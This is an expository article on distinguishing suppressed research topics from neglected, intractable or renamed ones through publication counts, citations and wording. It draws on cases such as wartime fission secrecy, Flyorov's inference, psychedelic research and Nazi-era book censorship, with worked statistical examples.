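# Telling suppressed research topics from neglected and intractable ones by their traces in the literature

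## How a topic comes to be missing from the literature

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of scientific publications: how many papers appear on a subject, which earlier papers they cite and what words they use. Most of its methods describe existing research, but they can also help explain why so little has appeared on a subject that ought to have attracted work. A government may have classified the research. Scientists may have avoided the subject out of caution or fear of a scandal. Perhaps nobody was interested, or many people tried and made no progress. In each case a search returns few papers or none, so telling these explanations apart requires some further trace in the literature.

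Traces of a missing topic have to come from a corpus, the body of papers, patents, books or grant abstracts that someone searches. A corpus records what people wrote down, released, and described in words that a search can match. A gap is a topic or combination of concepts with far less published work than one would expect from the work on related topics. Presumably no one has published on the effect of tides on medieval Latin grammar, but that is not a gap, because no related work suggests that there should be papers on it.

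*GAPMAP* (2025), a project that uses language models to find gaps in biomedical papers, separates explicit gaps, which authors announce, from implicit ones, which a reader has to infer by combining several statements. The sociologist Robert Merton called the announced kind "specified ignorance". Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, points out that researchers specify gaps selectively, passing over questions that seem unimportant, hard to reach or unlikely to bring in money. Readers can therefore infer little about why a gap exists from the fact that no one has announced it.

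### Three points at which work drops out

In the simplest case, nobody does the work. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes alcohol researchers who wanted to run trials of "controlled drinking", in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation. Alcoholics Anonymous had long campaigned for lifelong abstinence as the only treatment, and the prospect of a public fight kept many researchers from starting. A trial that never starts produces no data or rejected manuscript, and often no grant record.

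In other cases, people do the work but it isn't published. Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, a collection on how ignorance comes about, describes the magnetic stripes on the seafloor, which later helped to win acceptance for continental drift. By Proctor's account, the military kept their locations and even their existence secret until the 1950s because they were useful for finding submarines. The total amount of secret writing is hard to estimate. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, used 2001 figures to estimate that the United States was adding about 250 million classified pages a year, after subtracting what it released, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million. Galison estimated that the whole classified store was five to ten times the size of the open literature. Those pages include plans, cables and other paperwork, so the ratio can't be applied to research. Work also goes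 unpublished for more ordinary reasons. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* cites an estimate that 82% of US academic scientists have held on to data from projects they never finished.

Third, the work may be in the corpus under other words. "Health physics" began as the study of radiation hazards to nuclear workers, and Proctor notes that its founders kept the name vague to disguise what the projects were about. A search for the obvious terms would have missed the whole discipline.

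### Suppression, neglect, intractability and their lookalikes

Suppression means keeping people from doing, publishing or plainly describing work, whether by law, secrecy, funding rules, editors' decisions or agreement among researchers. Researchers self-censor when they limit their own topics or words without a direct order. A topic is neglected when too few people have had the interest, money or tools to study it. *Ecology's inattention to the city* gives the example of cities, which ecologists long overlooked. A topic is intractable when attempts to study it fail or nobody knows a promising approach. The question of what came before the Big Bang is a plausible example.

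Suppression differs from neglect in motive, which rarely appears in print. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* defines censorship as obstructing an idea from reaching an audience for reasons other than low quality. It distinguishes hard censorship, in which authorities use their power, from soft censorship, which works through ostracism and damage to reputations. It also acknowledges that scholars inadvertently hold back ideas they find too dull to publish. This is neglect under the definitions above, although a scholar whose paper is rejected as dull may not distinguish it from suppression.

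In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), Proctor proposed a similar classification of ignorance: a native state that knowledge has not yet reached, a by-product of looking at one thing and therefore not at another, and a deliberate ploy. The second and third correspond roughly to neglect and suppression. The first includes both questions that nobody has tried to answer and questions that everyone who tried has failed to answer, which a funder would want to distinguish.

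Several ordinary processes also empty out a topic without any of these three causes:

- Exhaustion: the work is finished. Chemists stopped hunting for new elements in nature once they had filled the available places in the periodic table.
- Refutation: the subject turns out not to exist. Papers on N-rays, a supposed form of radiation, dried up after Robert Wood showed in 1904 that observers went on seeing the rays when he had secretly removed part of the apparatus.
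- Renaming: hospitals dropped "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, and the research carried on as MRI.
- Absorption: another field takes over the questions, as control theory and computer science did with much of cybernetics.
- Incomplete databases: the work is public and the index lacks it. Technical reports, government papers and company documents, the so-called grey literature, often fall outside the standard indexes.

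### Where each kind of suppression acts

Research usually continues after it is classified. In the United States, an authorised official marks a document as secret, and every later document that draws on it inherits the mark. Galison counted about 260,000 original classifications in 2001 and nearly 33 million derivative ones. Nuclear weapons knowledge is secret without an official marking it. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, it is "born secret", classified from the moment anyone writes it down, even a person with no clearance. A classified field can therefore have staff, budgets and buildings but no papers in the open literature.

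A legal ban acts earlier, by prohibiting the research itself. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) include restrictions on human cloning among their examples in *Forbidden Knowledge*. A funding rule leaves the research legal but withholds money, as the United States did in the early 2000s with most research on embryonic stem cells. Private or foreign funders can step in, so one would expect the literature to be thinner but not empty. US federal agencies terminated thousands of research grants from early 2025 (*A call to action to advance global research priorities*), but a termination fits the definition of suppression only if officials chose the grant because of its topic. The scientists affected may leave little testimony. Wehling describes an ethnographic study by June Jeon, who found that researchers readily dropped subjects when the funding ended and told themselves that a mature scientist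 is open to new challenges.

Editors act later still, on finished manuscripts. Most archaeology journals refuse to publish artefacts without an acceptable provenance, because publication raises the price of looted objects. Researchers seem to accept such refusals more easily than refusals based on results. Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 US academics, of whom 36 agreed that editors should reject papers whose data came from unethical methods, and 37 disagreed that editors should reject papers because their results clash with social norms. The grounds for a rejection are hard to separate in practice, as Kempner and colleagues admit, and the corpus does not contain the rejected paper.

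Voluntary restraint is a collective decision by the researchers themselves. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists called for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, and physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission before the United States entered the Second World War. Such a decision has a date, though the date may become public only later.

Self-censorship generally cannot be traced to a date. *Scientometric analyses of studies on the role of innate variation* treats it as subtler than control by funders or editors, because scientists avoid the topic of their own accord. One of Kempner's interviewees refused to work with primates and used only mice and fruit flies, to "lunatic-proof my life" against animal rights activists. The interviewee kept publishing, and the papers would not reveal this choice. CBS News reported from the same interviews that half the scientists felt constrained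 by formal limits and even more by unspoken ones. Kempner chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common they are. *Science under Threat* (2026), a study of economics, finds that experiences of censorship appear relatively common in academia, but the recent research it reviews does not settle how far they bias the content of science.

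### Undone science

The best-known attempt to study missing research as a subject comes from the sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel. Frickel and colleagues use "undone science" to mean areas of research that go unfunded, incomplete or ignored although social movements or other civic groups think them worth pursuing. Hess calls it "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", in a passage quoted in Science for the People's *Science as Social Struggle*. Funders and industries set the research agenda, and they tend to leave out questions that would mainly help people with less power.

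One of their cases concerns chlorine. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, argued that industry should give up most uses of it. Regulators were assessing chlorinated chemicals one at a time. The critics replied that systematic screening was "undoable" because there were tens of thousands of these chemicals, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and they mixed and broke down in ways nobody could predict. They also complained that a century of investment in chlorine chemistry had left the alternatives undeveloped. The screening problem is intractable and the lack of work on alternatives looks like neglect, but both gaps belong to the same controversy and carry the same label.

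The label also depends on who applies it. Frickel and colleagues borrow the term "negative knowledge" for knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth having, and they observe that one group's undone science can be another's negative knowledge. A corpus search cannot settle that disagreement, but it might detect an imbalance in what gets studied. According to *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, where studies of a product's risks are missing, there is often a much larger body of industry-funded research supporting its safety.

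### What each cause would predict

A signature is a measurable pattern in a corpus that is more likely under one cause of a gap than under the others. The table lists the patterns one would expect from how each cause works. These predictions are untested, and some may well be wrong.

| Cause | Publication counts | Surrounding literature | Citations | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification or legal ban | Sudden drop, or near zero from the start | Stays dense | Follow-on work stops abruptly | Vaguer or substitute terms |
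| Loss of funding | Decline as grants run out | Continues where other money exists | Slow fading | Little change |
| Editorial refusal or voluntary restraint | Drop in participating journals or groups | Continues | Older papers keep some citations | Open mention of a policy, sometimes later |
| Self-censorship | Gradual thinning, no clear date | Dense, but stops short of the topic | Authors avoid sensitive papers | Euphemism or silence |
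| Neglect | Low throughout | Thin, or split between fields | Few, with no break | Plain terms; may appear as "future work" |
| Intractability | Bursts of attempts, then decline | Dense, with partial results | Early attempts remain reference points | Plain talk of obstacles and failure |
| Exhaustion or refutation | Rise, then decline | Moves to other questions | Textbook citations, or critical ones that cease | Settled or dismissive |
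| Renaming or absorption | Old term falls as another rises | Same authors carry on | Links run across the change | New standard vocabulary |
| Incomplete database | Low in one index, normal in another | Holes follow language, venue or period | References to items with no record | No change |

No single trace is enough to identify why a topic is missing. A dense surrounding literature is equally consistent with a ban and with a famous unsolved problem. Publication counts that are low throughout, with no sudden change, could mean that nobody cared about the topic or that everybody in the field learned early on to leave it alone. Wording looks more promising for telling those two cases apart, but only if someone has written something. An analyst would also need the base rate, which is the share of all gaps that have a given cause. Unremarkable gaps are plentiful. *Filling holes in science draws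 collective attention* (2026) reports that most of the more complex holes in science remain unexplored.

### Mixed causes, and who needs to separate them

Each row of the table also gives a gap one cause, but many gaps have several. Suppose a government lifts a research ban after twenty years. By then the subject has no laboratories and few people able to supervise a student, and grant reviewers have nobody to consult. The gap that the ban created now persists through neglect. More generally, Proctor notes that things that become unknown through suppression or apathy can stay unknown without further effort. In a case from Schiebinger's history of colonial botany, even the original cause is unclear. European traders brought home quinine and the potato but not the knowledge of plants that women in the West Indies used to end pregnancies, and possibly no one ever decided to exclude it.

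Suppression in one place can also make a problem elsewhere look intractable. If Proctor is right about the seafloor data, geologists arguing over continental drift lacked evidence that the navy already had, and an observer counting papers might have concluded that the theory had stalled because it was weak. It is often better to ask separately why a gap began and why it persists.

The reason a topic is missing matters in practice. Historians who mistake a secret programme for a lack of interest will get the period wrong, and Proctor has called for a "history of scientific nonevents" that explains discoveries that did not happen. Funders can often remedy neglect with money, but money is unlikely to help much with a problem that nobody knows how to attack. Where a restriction is still in force, the first step is to find out whether there is a good reason for it. In Galison and Cohen's interview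 *Peter Galison*, Galison remarks that "even blocked knowledge reveals something". Intelligence analysts have long had reason to look for gaps in a rival's publications, because a gap may point to secret work.

Why a topic is missing now also matters to builders of automated research systems, which look for gaps in the literature and propose work to fill them. The BLAZE system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sorts gaps into unresolved problems, methodological bottlenecks, missing data, poor evaluation, chances to carry ideas between disciplines, and remaining doubts from peer review or replication. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students a different list of six and warns them that AI tools tend to call a gap important without saying why. Neither list includes topics that people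 have deliberately left alone.

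## Sudden drops in publication after an active period

A topic that once drew dozens of papers a year and now draws almost none is easier to investigate than one that never had any. The earlier papers show that people had the interest and the means to work on it, so long-standing neglect is an unlikely explanation. An analyst can also compare the date of the drop with the dates of laws, wars and budget cuts. But publication can also fall for reasons other than suppression, and some apparent drops are only noise.

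### Measuring a drop

Raw counts mislead because whole fields grow and shrink. Analysts therefore usually divide the number of papers on a topic by the number in the surrounding field. Suppose a topic in physics has this record (the figures are invented):

| Year | Papers in the field | Papers on the topic | Topic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4,200 | 46 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 4,400 | 53 | 1.2% |
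| 4 | 4,600 | 60 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 67 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 3,600 | 45 | 1.25% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% |

The topic's share of the field's papers rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year over the first five years. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached 1.5% in year 6 and 1.6% in year 7, which gives forecasts of 54 papers and about 38. The topic's annual output fell by 82% between years 5 and 7, but the field's output halved in the same period. The topic's output in year 7 was 69% below the forecast.

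The simplest test treats publication as a Poisson process, in which papers are independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a yearly count is then the square root of its expected value, or about 6.2 papers in year 7. Twelve papers is more than four standard deviations below the forecast, and chance alone would produce a count that low less than once in a million tries. The shortfall of nine papers in year 6 is small enough to be chance.

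The one-in-a-million probability is too low, because papers aren't independent. A single group may write four in a year, and a conference may publish fifteen at once. If the variance is three times what the Poisson model assumes, the standard deviation rises to 10.7 and the probability to about 0.7%. An analyst who scanned a thousand topics would then expect about seven drops of this size by chance alone. The forecast is also uncertain, because it extends a line through only five points.

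Publication delay can explain why year 6 looks almost normal. Suppose a ban took effect on the first day of that year and papers take nine months from submission to print. The journals would already hold about three quarters of the papers due that year, or roughly 40 of the 54. An analyst with only yearly totals would probably date the ban a year late and might blame the wrong event. Counting papers by submission date, which many journals print, avoids this problem. The most recent years need a separate correction because databases take time to index new papers, which makes almost any series seem to fall at the end.

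If the analyst knows the date of a possible cause, the standard method is the Chow test, which measures how much better separate trend lines before and after that date fit the data than a single line through the whole series. An analyst with no date in mind can test every year and keep the strongest result, but testing many years makes a false positive more likely, so the threshold must be higher. In a long series where only the average level shifts, the test statistic must exceed about 3.8 at the usual 5% level if the analyst chose the date beforehand, and nearly 9 if the analyst searched the middle 70% of the series.

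### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Nuclear fission is the best-documented case of a subject that went from a burst of papers to near silence. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens report in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and that three American laboratories confirmed it within two days. About a hundred papers on fission appeared in 1939, and Louis Turner of Princeton reviewed many of them the following January.

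Some physicists thought of secrecy almost at once. John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in a laboratory notebook on 27 January that the group had agreed to keep its result "rigorously quiet". Badash and colleagues think this could not have worked, because other laboratories could make the same discovery independently.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, pursued the idea furthest. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. Szilard had already persuaded the British government to keep a patent on chain reactions secret, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission had made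 a chain reaction realistic, he asked Fermi to keep the work at Columbia quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!"

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on restrictions. No cable came for weeks. In mid-March Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and just submitted their papers, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the papers.

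On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a practical plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. But the French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they feared losing priority and the money to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly credited the Washington group with the key result. On 7 April they sent a second paper, which estimated three to four neutrons per fission,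 and the Columbia papers went to print as well.

Weart judges that the scheme came "within an inch of success", but it left almost no trace in the literature because it delayed a few papers for a few weeks at most. The second French paper had larger effects, prompting George Thomson to warn the British government and two groups of German scientists to write to ministries in Berlin.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld work on fission. American scientists went on publishing, and in 1940 began to withhold a few individual papers. In February Szilard concluded from a long calculation that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print the calculation. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi and Anderson had also found that carbon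 absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked too. In late May Turner held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for fission.

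These were among the most consequential of the withheld papers. Weart points out that German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave it up as a moderator and never obtained enough of the rare alternative, deuterium. The American figure might have corrected their error. Yet no test on publication counts could have detected the loss, because only four papers were missing and the Poisson standard deviation is ten in a subject with about a hundred papers a year.

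The general drop came in the summer. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the step before plutonium, but had not seen its connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors. They agreed to send fission papers to the committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others privately. The government took no part in this; in late April a navy admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they felt necessary.

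### What Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov) was a young Soviet physicist. Flerov and Petrjak (1940) reported in the July issue of the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without being hit by a neutron. By April 1942, Flyorov was in the Soviet air force and had come to believe, from reading journals, that the United States had a secret nuclear project. He wrote to Stalin that month and urged him to start one.

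Accounts differ on what Flyorov found in American journals. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he found no new papers on nuclear physics. That is probably too broad. According to Weart, Breit's subcommittee dealt with uranium and fission, and it let some papers through even on those subjects. A reader in 1942 would have found almost nothing on fission but still some papers on other nuclear physics.

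In another version, the clue was that nobody replied to Flyorov's own discovery. The bookseller Ptak quotes the weapons scientist Herbert York, who quotes Igor Golovin, an assistant to the head of the Soviet project. Golovin said that the complete lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The claim comes through a long chain of quotation, but it is plausible, because spontaneous fission mattered to anyone working on chain reactions and Flyorov's letter came out just as Breit's committee was starting work. Still, many good papers attract no early response, and two years of silence about one letter would mean little without the wider disappearance.

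Retellings often include a third observation, that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in journals altogether. If Flyorov did notice this, it was useful, because physicists who had merely lost interest in fission would have published on other topics. Weart's article doesn't mention Flyorov, so we can't use it to tell which version is right.

Flyorov had also been trying to persuade colleagues and officials to resume nuclear research before he saw the journals, and according to the review, the lack of new papers made him more determined. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a letter to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. For someone who already thought a bomb feasible, the missing papers were good evidence that somebody was building one, whereas a reader who thought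 it impossible might have concluded that the Americans had given up.

The letter probably mattered less than the legend suggests, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a spy in London had supplied a British report on the feasibility of a bomb by October 1941, six months before the letter. Moscow did nothing with the report at first, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work had arrived.

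### The war as a rival explanation

Flyorov was right, but the same silence could have arisen without a bomb project. *TIME* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one and that other journals were also getting thinner. This general shrinkage cannot explain the near disappearance of a topic, since halving a journal would roughly halve the papers on each subject in it. Dividing the number of papers on a topic by the total in its field partly corrects for the shrinkage. But *TIME* attributed the thin issues to a shortage of research that wasn't secret, so suppression had also reduced the total, and dividing by it hides part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

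The same item reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications. Its readers could have learned of the policy without counting papers. But they could not have told from the policy which subjects led to weapons, because it covered research with even indirect military significance.

Other war work is a more serious rival explanation, because it took nuclear physicists in particular. The radar laboratory that opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 recruited many of them, including Alvarez. They stopped publishing, and their new work was secret too, so Flyorov could not tell from the missing names whether they were building radar sets or bombs. Soviet nuclear physicists had also moved to other war work. Flyorov himself was training as an engineer for bombers, and Kurchatov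 was protecting ships and submarines against mines.

The order of events helps somewhat in telling suppression from a general move to war work. Breit's committee began work in June 1940, before the radar laboratory existed and a year and a half before the United States entered the war. If fission papers thinned out while the rest of American physics carried on, a general move to war work would be a poor explanation. However, a reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion at the end of 1940 would have wrongly credited the United States with a bomb programme, because President Roosevelt approved exploring a bomb only in October 1941, about sixteen months after the committee started. The silence in 1940 was evidence only that some physicists feared a bomb was possible.

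A comparison across countries, drawn from Weart's article and Holloway's interview, gives more reason for caution:

| Country | Open work on fission stops | Immediate reason | Bomb work in spring 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | After September 1939 | Scientists withhold papers | Government has decided to build a bomb |
| Germany | After September 1939 | Scientists withhold papers | Research that never becomes an attempt to build one |
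| United States | From June 1940 | Physicists' committee screens papers | Roosevelt has approved exploratory work |
| Soviet Union | June 1941 | Invasion halts most research | No project yet |

The Soviet row is the strongest counterexample to inferring secrecy from a drop in publication. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had published several papers on chain reactions, and in 1941 they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. The German invasion kept the paper with that calculation out of print. An American who counted Soviet papers in early 1942 would have found much the same silence that Flyorov found in American journals, but would have been wrong to conclude, as Flyorov did, that the research had become secret.

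The German case shows that a drop in publication is also a poor guide to the size of the project behind it. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project involved about 1,000 people in total. Readers could not have told from the missing papers how far it lagged behind the American one.

Because the dates differ, the four countries' combined output would decline over nearly two years, which looks more like fading interest than suppression. An analyst is more likely to find the breaks by counting each country's papers separately. Even then, a few papers get published despite suppression. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, hesitated before publishing a calculation of critical mass (the amount of material needed for an explosion), which Zeldovich and Khariton then used for their own.

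### Authors who vanish

An analyst can partly trace where the researchers went by following individual authors, but not by counting papers by subject. An author who starts publishing on another topic instead has changed direction, whether by choice or under pressure, while one who stops publishing on everything has left the open literature.

When a productive author stops publishing, chance is rarely a good explanation. If papers arrive as a Poisson process, a physicist who averages three a year has about a 0.25% probability of publishing none in two years. But people also retire, fall ill, become deans or take jobs in industry. If 4% of a field's active authors leave the literature each year for such reasons, nearly 8% leave over two years, about thirty times the figure for chance. A single disappearance is therefore very weak evidence of suppression.

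Several disappearances at once are harder to dismiss than one. If each of ten leading authors on a topic has an independent 8% probability of leaving within two years, the probability that eight or more do so is about one in 15 million. The independence assumption is weak, however, because co-authors often share a laboratory and a grant, and they may stop together because the laboratory closed. The evidence would be stronger if the authors came from separate institutions with no shared funder, or if there were signs that they were still professionally active, such as entries in staff directories or attendance at conferences without giving a paper.

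A gap in publication can have several causes in succession. Khariton's work on chain reactions stopped in 1941 because of the German invasion. By the end of 1942 Kurchatov was recruiting him for the bomb project, and from 1946 he directed the Soviet weapons laboratory. According to Holloway, outsiders did not know of his role until the 1980s. The literature does not show when ordinary war work ended and secret nuclear work began.

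*Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (2024) tries to infer nuclear ambitions from the papers that people do publish. It treats an author's papers as partial evidence of a longer plan. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal that would explain a series of actions, and Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each candidate goal as new papers appear. For example, a sequence of papers on fuel, cooling and reactor materials would fit a plan to build a reactor better than it would fit a general interest in physics.

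The demonstration used 29,196 records from Scopus, a large index of publications, to study a civil nuclear capability. It is a proof of concept for predicting where open research is heading and doesn't test whether a halt in publication indicates a secret programme. If authors move into classified work, the model loses data on them just when their work becomes most interesting. Unless it explicitly allows for hidden activity, it may attribute the drop in publications to a loss of interest.

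Co-authorship could help explain a sudden drop in publication. If a physicist stops publishing while former collaborators continue to work on the same questions, the reason is probably personal. If the whole group stops, except for students on unrelated projects, something has probably happened to the subject. To know how often this rule is right, researchers would have to test it on programmes whose history is now public and on a similar number of laboratories that simply closed.

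### When the papers come back

When a restriction ends, the analyst has a second date to test. If suppression was holding work back, papers should return soon after that date. The withheld fission papers fit this well. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, listed 18 withheld letters and articles in March 1946, and many of them appeared in the April issue. Two of these were short letters reporting the discovery of plutonium, submitted more than five years earlier, in January and March 1941.

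Dates like these are unusually strong evidence. New equipment or a new grant can make a field grow quickly, but neither explains why a manuscript was finished five years before it was published. Editorial delays seldom last that long, and they are unlikely to affect a whole group of papers on one subject and end for all of them in the same month. When Breit proposed the scheme to his fellow physicists in 1940, he expected the papers to appear eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

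The release involved more hesitation than the April issue suggests. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would harm research but worried about what he called "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had chaired the wartime project's declassification committee, told Tate that the papers belonged to their authors but that a prudent editor should still seek advice. The restriction then continued in a different form under the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 and which brought in the "born secret" rule.

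Eighteen papers is also a small number. Physicists had published about a hundred in 1939 alone, and five more years of open work would have produced far more than Tate had on file. Much of the missing research existed as internal project reports, and some had never been done. A burst of old manuscripts can therefore confirm suppression and still badly understate how much it removed. An analyst cannot credit the growth that followed to the end of censorship alone, because after 1945 nuclear physics also had reactors, a supply of artificial isotopes and large government budgets, and terms from wartime secret patents were starting to spread.

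Psychedelic research is a less clear-cut case. Psychiatrists studied LSD intensively in the 1950s and early 1960s, producing more than a thousand clinical papers by a widely repeated estimate. In the United States, a 1962 drug law tightened the rules for testing new medicines and required evidence from controlled studies. The main manufacturer, Sandoz, stopped supplying LSD in the mid-1960s. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 then put LSD and psilocybin in the most restrictive category, and a United Nations treaty followed in 1971. Research with patients had begun to decline before these strictest controls arrived. A test for a break in 1970 would therefore miss the earlier part of the decline, and its result might lead researchers to attribute to the ban a decline that stricter standards of evidence had helped to cause.

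The size of the measured drop also depends on the search terms. For this purpose, the right count is of treatment trials. A count of every article that mentions LSD would show a much milder fall, because animal experiments and papers on poisoning and drug abuse continued.

Human studies of psychedelics resumed on a small scale around 1990 and became much more common after 2006, when researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a prominent psilocybin study. The drugs were still in the most restrictive legal category, but regulators had become willing to approve individual studies, private donors were paying for them, and brain imaging had given researchers new things to measure. These changes all came within a couple of decades, so it is impossible to tell from the publication record alone how much each contributed.

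Research on climate engineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to offset warming, was not banned, but many scientists avoided it because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. Scientists had proposed adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere as early as the 1970s. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that the idea deserved serious research. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported publication and wrote in a companion article that others had opposed publishing the essay for reasons that were not wholly scientific. The literature grew from a few papers a year to dozens within several years.

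Researchers could respond quickly because they already had climate models and needed only to run them with different assumptions. The growth in papers could mean that reluctance had held the subject back, but it could also mean that the subject became more urgent as emissions kept rising, or that a famous scientist's essay drew attention to a topic nobody had been avoiding. Cicerone's disclosure is therefore better evidence of self-censorship than the growth curve. Modelling studies multiplied, but outdoor experiments remained rare, and several were cancelled partly because of public opposition. Counting all the papers together would give the false impression that the restraint had ended for outdoor experiments too.

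The speed of a field's recovery is weak evidence for or against suppression, because it depends heavily on how long the field was closed. If a tenth of its specialists leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59% remain after five years and only 7% after twenty-five. On that assumption, fission research would restart within months after its shorter gap, while clinical psychedelic research would have to train a new generation after its longer one, even if suppression had caused both gaps. Fields that nobody suppressed can also grow fast, as neural network research did when it revived after the lean years that followed 1969.

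The first papers after the gap are more informative than the slope of the publication curve. If they use methods that were available before the drop, and their authors had already worked on the subject, a lifted restriction is a good explanation for the return. If most of them depend on an instrument that did not exist before the drop, or were paid for by the same new funder, the instrument or the funding is probably a better explanation. Old submission dates are stronger evidence than any of these, but they exist only where the authors finished their papers and an editor kept them.

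## Comparing a topic with places and subjects the restriction does not reach

An analyst who forecasts from a topic's own past will attribute to the restriction the effects of anything else that changed in the same year, such as a war, a recession or a backlog at the journals. A comparison group of similar authors, places, languages or subjects reduces this risk if the restriction does not reach it but most other causes would. If American papers on a subject fall by half while British and Japanese papers keep increasing, the subject is probably not a dead end, and scientists in general have not lost interest in it. The cause is more likely to be specific to the United States, though it could still be an ordinary budget cut.

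### Difference-in-differences

Economists call the standard calculation difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the restricted group with the change in the comparison group over the same years. Suppose a country bans research on a topic, and the yearly numbers of papers look like this (the figures are invented):

| Papers per year | Before the ban | After the ban | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
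| Banned topic, country with the ban | 80 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Banned topic, other countries | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| Neighbouring topic, country with the ban | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Neighbouring topic, other countries | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |

After the ban, the country published 50 papers a year on the topic, down from 80, while other countries published 15 more a year than before. If the country had also added 15, it would have published 95 a year, 45 more than it did.

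Countries differ in size, so analysts often compare proportional changes in output rather than numbers of papers. Output on the topic grew by 25% elsewhere. The same growth would have taken the country from 80 papers to 100, but it published only 50, which is 50% below expectation.

That estimate is too high if the country was losing ground in science anyway, as its output on the neighbouring topic suggests. On that topic, the country's output fell to 0.90 of its earlier level while output elsewhere rose to 1.20, so the country's output relative to elsewhere fell to 0.90/1.20, or 0.75, of its earlier level. Multiplying the expected 100 papers by 0.75 gives a new expectation of 75. The 50 papers that appeared are a third below that, so the ban seems to have removed a third of the country's output on the banned topic rather than half.

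The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the groups would have kept moving together without the restriction. An analyst can check whether they moved together for several years beforehand, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without it. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, add that the restriction should come as a surprise. Researchers who expect a restriction may change their plans early, which would make the years just before it an unfair baseline.

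### Names in German books under the Nazis

The comparison group can also be another language. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, counted words in more than five million books scanned by Google, about 4% of all books ever published. The name of the Jewish painter Marc Chagall rose rapidly in both English and German books from the late 1910s. The rise continued in English, but in German his full name appeared only once between 1936 and 1944, then nearly 100 times between 1946 and 1954.

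Michel and colleagues looked for other victims without starting from a blacklist by computing a "suppression index" for thousands of people. The index divides the frequency of a person's name in German books from 1933 to 1945 by its mean frequency in two comparison periods, 1925–1933 and 1955–1965. An index of 0.1 means that the name was a tenth as common as in the comparison periods.

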